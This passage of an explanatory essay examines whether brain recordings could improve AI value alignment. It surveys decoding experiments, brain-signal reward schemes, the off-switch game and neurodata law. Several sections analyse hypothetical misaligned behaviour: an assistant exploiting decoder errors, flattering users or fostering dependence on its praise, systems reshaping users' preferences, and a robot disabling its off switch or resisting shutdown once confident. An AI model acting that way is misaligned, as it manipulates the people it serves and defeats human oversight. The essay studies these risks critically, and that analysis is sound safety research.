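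| Who the decoder was tested on | Two levels of performance | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it was trained on | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The group it was trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| A new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| A new person, after some training on their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoders did no better than guessing on a new person, and a little of that person's own data helped only slightly. The researchers also tried to predict exactly how bad each action was. Their models explained about 80% of the variation when tested on people from the training group, but one tested on new people controlling the spacecraft explained 1%, or 23% after further training on their data.

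The scores for familiar people may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, with a new window starting every second or two, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. If one window was in the training data and its neighbour in the test data, a decoder could score well just by recognizing parts of recordings it was trained on. Differences between people's brains could also explain why the scores fell so sharply for new people.

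Neither of these papers trained an agent. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues did so in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (July 2026), using recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the robot arm. They replayed the recorded movements to a simulated arm that was learning the same task, and used the decoder's output in one of three ways: adding it to the reward, using it to decide how often the arm should revisit a recorded movement, or using it to change the movement's *Q-value*, the estimated total future reward from making that movement in that situation. For comparison, another arm learned from the same movements without any brain signal.

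Changing the Q-values worked best. The formula was

new value = (old value + confidence × typical value) × β

where the typical value is the average for movements that the decoder puts in the same class, and β sets the strength of the brain signal. Suppose a movement has an old value of 2, β is 1 and the decoder is 70% confident. If good movements are typically worth 4 and bad ones 1, the new value will be 4.8 if the decoder calls the movement good and 2.7 if it calls it bad. The arm will then favour movements that the decoder called good.

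Using the brain signal to decide which movements to revisit helped a little, and using it to change the reward had almost no effect. The signal helped only early in training, and made no difference once the arm succeeded on more than about a fifth of its attempts.

When Santaniello and colleagues deliberately added errors to the decoder's output, the gains shrank. They conclude that the brain signal caused the improvement. The test shows that the decoder's output mattered, but the decoder had learned to reproduce labels that depended on knowing how to do the task well. The arm might have learned at least as fast from those labels directly, without any recording of brain activity. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match what participants thought of the robot, and that they still need to compare their method with other kinds of human feedback.

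At best, these signals track a viewer's reaction to how well an agent is doing. Even that is uncertain, because the worst robots moved abruptly and sometimes threw the block, which could hold a viewer's attention whether or not she minded. Participants also described watching the spacecraft and Flappy Bird as "boring". More importantly, people can notice a mistake in something they don't value. Someone who disapproves of gambling would still notice if a robot dealt the cards wrongly, but a robot that learned from her reaction would get better at dealing without learning that she disapproves.

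### Telling whether someone likes a picture

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, came closer to measuring a preference. They showed ten people a written prompt and then an AI-generated image, and asked them to press a button to say whether they were satisfied with the image. A decoder trained on these answers predicted them from EEG with about 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder used activity from before the button press to avoid detecting the movement. The researchers excluded images that a participant rated inconsistently, so the figure doesn't include the cases where people were least sure.

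They then used the decoder to improve images. When it classified the viewer as dissatisfied, an AI model critiqued the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator made a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from about 65% to 92%. These models were not trained on the brain signal, which only determined when to stop revising.

A large part of this gain could come from filtering. Suppose the new images were no better than the old ones, so 65% were satisfactory, and the decoder classified 80% of images correctly. It would accept 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of images correctly and 0.35 × 0.2 = 7% by mistake. With enough attempts, 52/59 = 88% of the accepted images would be satisfactory. Automatic measures of image quality also improved, so the rewriting probably helped too, but rewriting doesn't require EEG.

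For most people, a button would do the same job more accurately. Zhang and colleagues developed the system for people who can't easily speak or move, such as some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). It could be very useful if it works as well for them as it did for the ten healthy participants. But because the decoder learned from button presses, the experiment can't show that EEG contains any information about preferences that button presses don't.

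### Training language models on moral judgements

Austin Meek, Artem Karpov and colleagues tried to use brain data to improve a language model's moral judgement directly. They hoped that learning to predict people's brain activity during moral reasoning would lead the model to represent moral situations more as people do, and so judge them better.

Meek and colleagues used data from MIT, where people in an fMRI scanner read short stories about intentional and accidental wrongdoing and rated them on a four-point scale. A full scan can have over 200,000 voxels, so they used a version that another group had reduced to 1,024 brain regions. They trained four language models to predict activity in these regions from the text of each story. The models, which included BERT and RoBERTa, are much smaller and older than current chatbots and are designed to classify text rather than write it.

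They also trained the models on the common-sense part of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with agreed answers. Then they measured how many new ETHICS questions each model answered correctly and how well its internal activity matched people's brain activity.

Over 450 training runs, the scans produced no consistent improvement on ETHICS. One version of BERT improved by 1 percentage point on the harder questions and 2.5 on the standard ones, but these gains were within the margin of error. Using a larger model raised scores more reliably than adding scans did.

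The models' internal activity also didn't become significantly more like people's brain activity, so the experiment couldn't properly test whether making a model more brain-like improves its moral judgement. Meek and colleagues don't consider the result strong evidence against using brain data. They suggest trying other models, better processing of the scans, and brain regions more closely linked to moral reasoning.

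Brain data have been more useful for perception. Donoso cites experiments in which fMRI data improved models that recognize objects or process sound, in one case with data from only eight people. Researchers can use the correct label for a photograph to check whether the brain data helped, but a correct answer is harder to find for a moral question.

### Reinforcement learning from human brain

Donoso proposes adding brain signals to the training of chatbots, in a method called *reinforcement learning from human brain*. People would rate a model's answers, as they do in RLHF, while researchers recorded their brain activity. The model would then learn to produce answers with a high average value of

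rating score + α × brain signal − β × drift

The rating score comes from an ordinary reward model. The brain signal is a number based on activity in regions such as the vmPFC and ventral striatum, and α sets how much it counts. The last term stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Researchers couldn't scan someone's reaction to every answer the model produced during training, so a second model would predict the brain signal for new answers. Brain signals could also be used to weight ratings. If activity in the vmPFC suggested that someone was unsure of a rating, that rating could count for less.

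The proposal is theoretical. Donoso, who works for the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, presents it as a framework for future experiments and doesn't claim to show that it works.

One difficulty is choosing α, the weight given to the brain signal when it is added to the rating. Suppose one answer has a rating score of 7 and a brain signal of 2, while another has a rating score of 6 and a brain signal of 5. With α at 0.2, the first answer wins by 7.4 to 7. With α at 0.5, the second wins by 8.5 to 8. If the second answer is more honest but less flattering, the higher α may be better. If it is merely more exciting, using the higher α will train the model to excite people. We can't work out the right α from the scans, because it depends on whether we should trust the rating or the brain signal when they disagree.

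The proposal's central claim is that brain recordings contain information about values that is missing from behaviour. To test this, researchers need cases where the behaviour is the same but the values differ. Suppose two people both give an answer four stars, one because she agrees with it and the other to be polite. If their brain activity predicted which of them would still endorse the answer a month later, that would be good evidence for the claim. The evidence would be stronger if researchers couldn't make the same prediction from how long each person took to give the rating or how confident they said they were.

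Donoso cites the image experiment as possible early evidence for using brain signals in alignment, but it can't settle whether they help, because its decoder was trained to reproduce button presses. The shopping and crowdfunding experiments are more relevant. In those, brain data improved predictions based on prices and star ratings, but not those based on people's own ratings. These experiments measured what people chose, which may differ from what they would endorse.

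### How much can models learn without brain data?

Some information missing from ratings is still available from behaviour. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked people to rate descriptions of actions on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, and to judge how similar pairs of actions were. AI agents then repeatedly chose from ten actions and received rewards based on people's ratings.

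Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy. If it recognizes which other actions people would consider similar, it can avoid them without trying each one. Meek and colleagues had hoped to make their models' representations more human-like with scans, whereas Wynn and colleagues measured how human-like a model's representations were by asking people simple questions.

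In a 2025 study, Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did in almost every experiment. The further training also made the model's internal activity better at predicting people's brain activity, although it included no brain data.

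A model can therefore become more brain-like by learning from behaviour, and at least some of the information in brain scans must also be available from text and choices. The scans may still contain extra information, since Centaur's match with brain activity was far from perfect. Centaur learned to predict people's mistakes along with their better choices, so we can't use it to determine which choices they would endorse.

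### Would the money be better spent on more ratings?

Even if brain data help a model predict people's value judgements, collecting more ratings might help more. To find out, researchers could give two teams the same budget and the same language model. One team would spend everything on ratings, and the other would collect fewer ratings but record brain activity alongside them. The researchers would then compare how well the two models predicted new people's value judgements on new topics.

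Suppose two teams each have $10,000 to spend on ratings. The first buys ordinary ratings at $1 each and gets 10,000. The second buys ratings with fMRI at $10 each and gets 1,000. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the first team's error would be about a third of the second's (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). For the second team to do as well, each rating with a scan would have to be as useful as ten ordinary ones.

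EEG might do better. Donoso argues that adding it to a rating session would raise the cost only slightly. If a rating with EEG cost $1.25, the second team could buy 8,000 of them, and each would need to be only 25% more useful than an ordinary rating.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct errors that most raters share, such as a tendency to overrate flattering answers. Brain data are most likely to help with these errors, so the test should include questions where the researchers expect people's first ratings to be misleading.

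The researchers would also need a fair way to score the models. Testing them on more quick ratings would favour the team that had collected more of those, while testing them on brain activity would favour the team that had recorded it. A better target would be the judgements people make after having time to think, learn the relevant facts and hear opposing arguments. A third team could use the same brain data with the recordings shuffled between ratings, to check that any improvement came from the brain signals. A fourth could spend its money on cheaper additions, such as response times, confidence ratings or similarity judgements.

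Nobody seems to have published a test like this. Researchers could start with a smaller one using the MIT scans, because the dataset also includes the ratings people gave in the scanner. They could train one model on the ratings alone and another on the ratings and scans together, then see which did better on new moral questions. Meek and colleagues adapted their code to use the ratings but didn't run the experiment.

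## Would values inferred from brains make AI systems safer?

Even if brain recordings helped a language model predict people's considered judgements in such a test, that would not show that the model was safer. A system with accurate information about what someone wants can use it to serve, manipulate or overrule her.

### The hopeful case

Some alignment researchers hope that brain-computer interfaces could provide more and better data. Someone who answers questions at a keyboard for half an hour produces a few pages of text, while a headset could record her brain activity the whole time. Training a model to imitate some of that activity as well as her sentences might also make its reasoning more like hers.

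These researchers also suggest using brain signals in *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Recordings of the judge's brain might show that she found an argument convincing, funny and slightly distasteful, and few people could rate every argument on 15 such scales at once. Supporters admit that the idea is sketchy and may be no better than asking for more detailed ratings, or measuring heart rate and pupil size.

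The podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, with the co-founder of a neurotechnology company, presents brain signals as a way for AI systems to understand much better what people truly value. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a plan to find "value spaces" in a very large collection of brain recordings, possibly without labels, and use them to steer AI models. But without labels, researchers would still have to work out which patterns reflected values and which reflected moods or habits of attention.

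*Neuroscience and Alignment* argues more boldly that the human brain is a "working example of a value-aligned system", which researchers can study by ordinary scientific methods. It presents this approach as easier than the main alternatives, which are to build AI systems that accept correction or to keep untrustworthy ones under control. The hope is that a few separable mechanisms in the brain produce our values. If every part of the brain turns out to matter, the paper's outlook for methods like RLHF is pessimistic too, because they would leave something out.

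A commenter replies that human morals suit the circumstances they developed in, among other people and in brains of a certain size, and might not survive a move to a brain 357 times larger. The post's author answers that even a mind like that would probably keep its drive not to kill its friends and family for something meaningless. That may be true, but fairness could be easier to lose. If people are fair partly because they need others to cooperate with them, a system that needed nobody might understand fairness perfectly without acting fairly.

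*Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that the hopeful case addresses the wrong problem. On this view, an AI system may already understand human values perfectly well without acting on them, and the difficulty is getting it to pursue a chosen aim at all.

### What happens when a system pursues the signal?

The obvious way to make a system act on decoded values is to reward it for raising the decoded signal. This makes the signal a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what we want. A proxy can work well in tests but fail badly once a system optimizes strongly for it.

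Suppose a woman wears an EEG headset while an assistant advises her about money, and a decoder scores her approval of each answer from 0 to 10. The decoder is almost always right. But one possible answer in 10,000 gets a 10 whatever she thinks of it, perhaps because it makes her clench her jaw and the decoder misclassifies the muscle activity as approval. The other answers never score above 9.

If the assistant drafts 10 answers and gives her the one that it predicts will score highest, the chance that it picks a misleading one is about 0.1%. If it drafts 100,000, the chance is

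1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

The decoder is the same in both cases, but the more thorough search almost always finds the decoder's mistake. Developers could correct it, but the assistant might then find another. They could also limit how far the assistant searches, which would make it safer but stop it from finding some unusually good answers.

The assistant can also raise the signal by changing the woman herself:

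| What the assistant does | Decoded approval | Her approval after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her she is overspending | 5 | 8 |
| Praises her judgement | 8 | 3 |
| Gets her used to needing its praise | 9 | 1 |
| Fools the decoder | 10 | 0 |

An assistant trained to raise the decoded score would prefer each row to the one above it. A better decoder would fix only the last row, because in the others she really feels the approval the decoder detects. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more extreme example. The best way to increase brain activity associated with reward is probably heroin, or an electric current through the reward centre. Since people can want things without liking them, she might not enjoy the result.

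Ratings have a similar weakness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users. But a user who notices that an assistant is flattering her can give it a low rating, even if she can't easily stop her brain from responding to the flattery. This limited control makes brain signals hard to fake, but it also makes it harder for people to object through them.

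### AI systems that change what people want

Chatbots can change people's preferences within a few weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less friendly and personal. (The "neural" in the title refers to the model's artificial network.) They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and asked them to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

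In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster over the month. Much of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run.

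Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them to one or the other at random (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whichever they had originally wanted. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

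Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a man who expected an AI to be useless and found it quite helpful has learned something. But such changes cause trouble for a system that learns from people's reactions, because it can also influence those reactions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shapes people's wishes to suit its own ends while appearing to serve them.

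Suppose a woman values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of short videos at 4. After a month of recommendations, she values reading at 3 and videos at 9. A system designed to maximize her later reactions can get 9 an evening by changing her preferences, but only 6 by leaving them alone. By her original preferences, she is now 2 worse off each evening because she watches videos instead of reading. A perfect brain scanner could confirm all four numbers, but they wouldn't show whether the system should follow her original preferences or her new ones.

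Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe work by Carroll and colleagues showing that common training methods already favour some versions of a person's preferences over others. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people showed at the start, while RLHF favours their judgements after the interaction. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. This rule would reject the videos, but it is so strict that Kanwal and Tran expect it would often prevent a system from acting at all.

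Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may influence people. One is that the person should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back. The woman who now loves videos might well endorse what happened to her, so the system also needs other limits, such as one on manipulation. A system that tried never to change anyone could also do harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems which hold people to their past preferences could slow changes in a society's values.

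Brain recordings might be more useful as a check on AI systems than as a reward for training them. Researchers could scan people before and after a month with an assistant, without ever training the assistant on the results. If people wanted to use it more but enjoyed it less, that would be a warning sign. But Kirk and colleagues detected this pattern with questionnaires, so the scans would have to detect it earlier or more reliably to be worth the cost.

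### Would a better-informed system let people switch it off?

People could limit the damage from many of these errors if the system let them switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a system would allow this. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain how much a possible action is worth to her. It can take the action immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

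Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her. If she always makes the right decision, the averages are

acting alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

deferring: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot should defer, because she will stop the action whenever it is bad. Now suppose that brain data make the robot 95% sure the action is worth +10:

acting alone: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9

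deferring: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

Deferring is still better, but its advantage has fallen from 5 to 0.5. If the robot were certain, deferring would have no advantage.

People also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time |
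|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 95% confidence, the robot now does better by acting alone. In this example, when the robot estimates that the action is more likely to be good than bad, it should defer to her only if her error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. As it learns more from her brain, her error rate must be lower for it to have a reason to defer.

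An AI system should sometimes bypass the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that a system with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by acting on her preferences than by obeying her.

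The danger is that the robot may be confident and wrong. Suppose its decoder mistakes a craving for approval, so it is 95% sure that a smoker wants it to order cigarettes, when the real probability is 30%. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it places the order. The true averages are

acting alone: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4

deferring: 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × (−10) = 2

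Engineers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that unsure of what she wants wouldn't be useful. The robot's confidence has to match how often it is right, which is hard to check when nobody has an independent measure of what people want.

Brain data also weaken the argument for deference in another way. In the original game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source of information, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. A brain scanner would be such a source. At 50% confidence, the robot would average 5 if it disabled the switch and then read her preference perfectly, compared with 4 if it deferred to her and she erred 10% of the time.

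Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this defeats the approach. He argues that a capable system would learn everything it could about what people want and then have no further reason to defer. It would also foresee this, so it would resist being switched off even before it had finished learning. If its way of interpreting people was wrong from the start, it would end up confidently pursuing the wrong goal, and its initial uncertainty would not have helped. This is known as the *problem of fully updated deference*.

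*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a reply from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. He argued that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one at the start. He said a well-designed system would consider a wide range of possible goals and remain cautious while it still had more to learn. If it ended up with a goal only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule we currently know how to write would end up much further off.

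They disagree mainly about whether the system's model of people could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Brain data can correct some errors, such as an overestimate of how much a smoker enjoys cigarettes, but not a wrong rule for deciding whether her cravings or her regrets should count, because the system would interpret every new scan by the same rule. Other defenders of Russell's approach think that value learning only has to stay accurate enough for current systems, and that cognitive science could improve as AI does.

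It may also be possible to make a system accept correction even if it knows what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions that guarantee that it does in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) focuses on when people should oversee a system and does not require the system to learn their preferences. If such designs work outside simple models, developers could give a system better information about people without giving it a reason to bypass them.

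### Using neuroscience without decoding preferences

Steven Byrnes, who thinks that innate drives train the rest of the brain, has suggested building similar drives into AI. Researchers would work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce reactions such as compassion and guilt, then write similar reactions into an AI system's reward function. The system would develop its own values as it learned, much as a child does. Researchers would not have to scan users' brains or decide which signals represented their true preferences.

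This would require a much more detailed account of human social drives than neuroscientists have now, an AI system that learned enough like a brain for the drives to have similar effects, and probably something like an upbringing. The same drives can produce jealousy and spite. Engineers might want to leave those out, but they might not know whether compassion would still work properly without them. Even if they succeeded, the system might not care about everyone, since many people with ordinary social drives are kind to their friends and indifferent to strangers. The puddle objection also applies here, because the system could have abilities and circumstances unlike those of any human.

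Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal, *indirect normativity*, would use a model of a person's brain to ask her what she thinks. An AI system would aim for whatever she would recommend if she could reflect for a very long time in a simulated environment with enormous computing power. The system wouldn't have to run the simulation, because it could act on its best guess about her conclusions. For example, it could be fairly sure that she wouldn't recommend killing everyone, even if it couldn't predict her views on the ethics of farming.

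This proposal aims directly at endorsed preferences, and researchers wouldn't have to label parts of her brain as beliefs or desires. But they would need a mathematical description of her accurate enough to reproduce her reasoning. In 2024, scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show everything a brain does. Long isolation might also change her values or damage her judgement. And someone would have to choose whose reflection to use, or how to combine the conclusions of people who still disagreed.

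### Who would be scanned, and on what terms?

Even a perfect decoder would learn only from people whose brains researchers could record, which rules out future generations. fMRI excludes people with some metal implants and those who can't lie still in a narrow tube. EEG electrodes make poor contact through thick, tightly curled hair, and dark hair and skin absorb some of the light that fNIRS uses. A company might therefore find it easiest to record healthy adults who live near its laboratories and want the payment, but their values may differ from those of young children, people with severe disabilities and people in countries with few scanners.

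Refusals would also bias the data, because people who refuse to have their brains recorded may care more about privacy than those who agree. A model trained on volunteers would therefore probably underestimate how much people value privacy. Volunteers also can't be sure what they are agreeing to, since a better decoder might one day reveal something in their recordings that nobody could detect when they consented. If a volunteer withdrew consent, the company could delete the recording, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it would be much harder.

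In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for free and informed consent and for the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought. It advises against using neurotechnology on children for anything except treatment, and warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on how governments act on it.

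Existing laws on brain data vary widely. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator who had bought one of the company's headsets. Since 2024, Colorado's privacy law has required companies to get consent before processing neural data. But it covers only neural data used or intended for identification, so it may not cover a decoder that only estimates what someone likes. California treats neural data as sensitive and lets people limit some uses of it. Its definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so it wouldn't cover a guess about someone's mood based on her typing.

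The European Union's data protection law doesn't mention neural data by name, though its strict rules on health data may often apply. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act lists satisfaction as an example of an emotion, so a company that paid people in Europe to rate chatbot answers, and used EEG to tell whether they were satisfied, could be breaking the law even if they had all agreed to wear the headsets.
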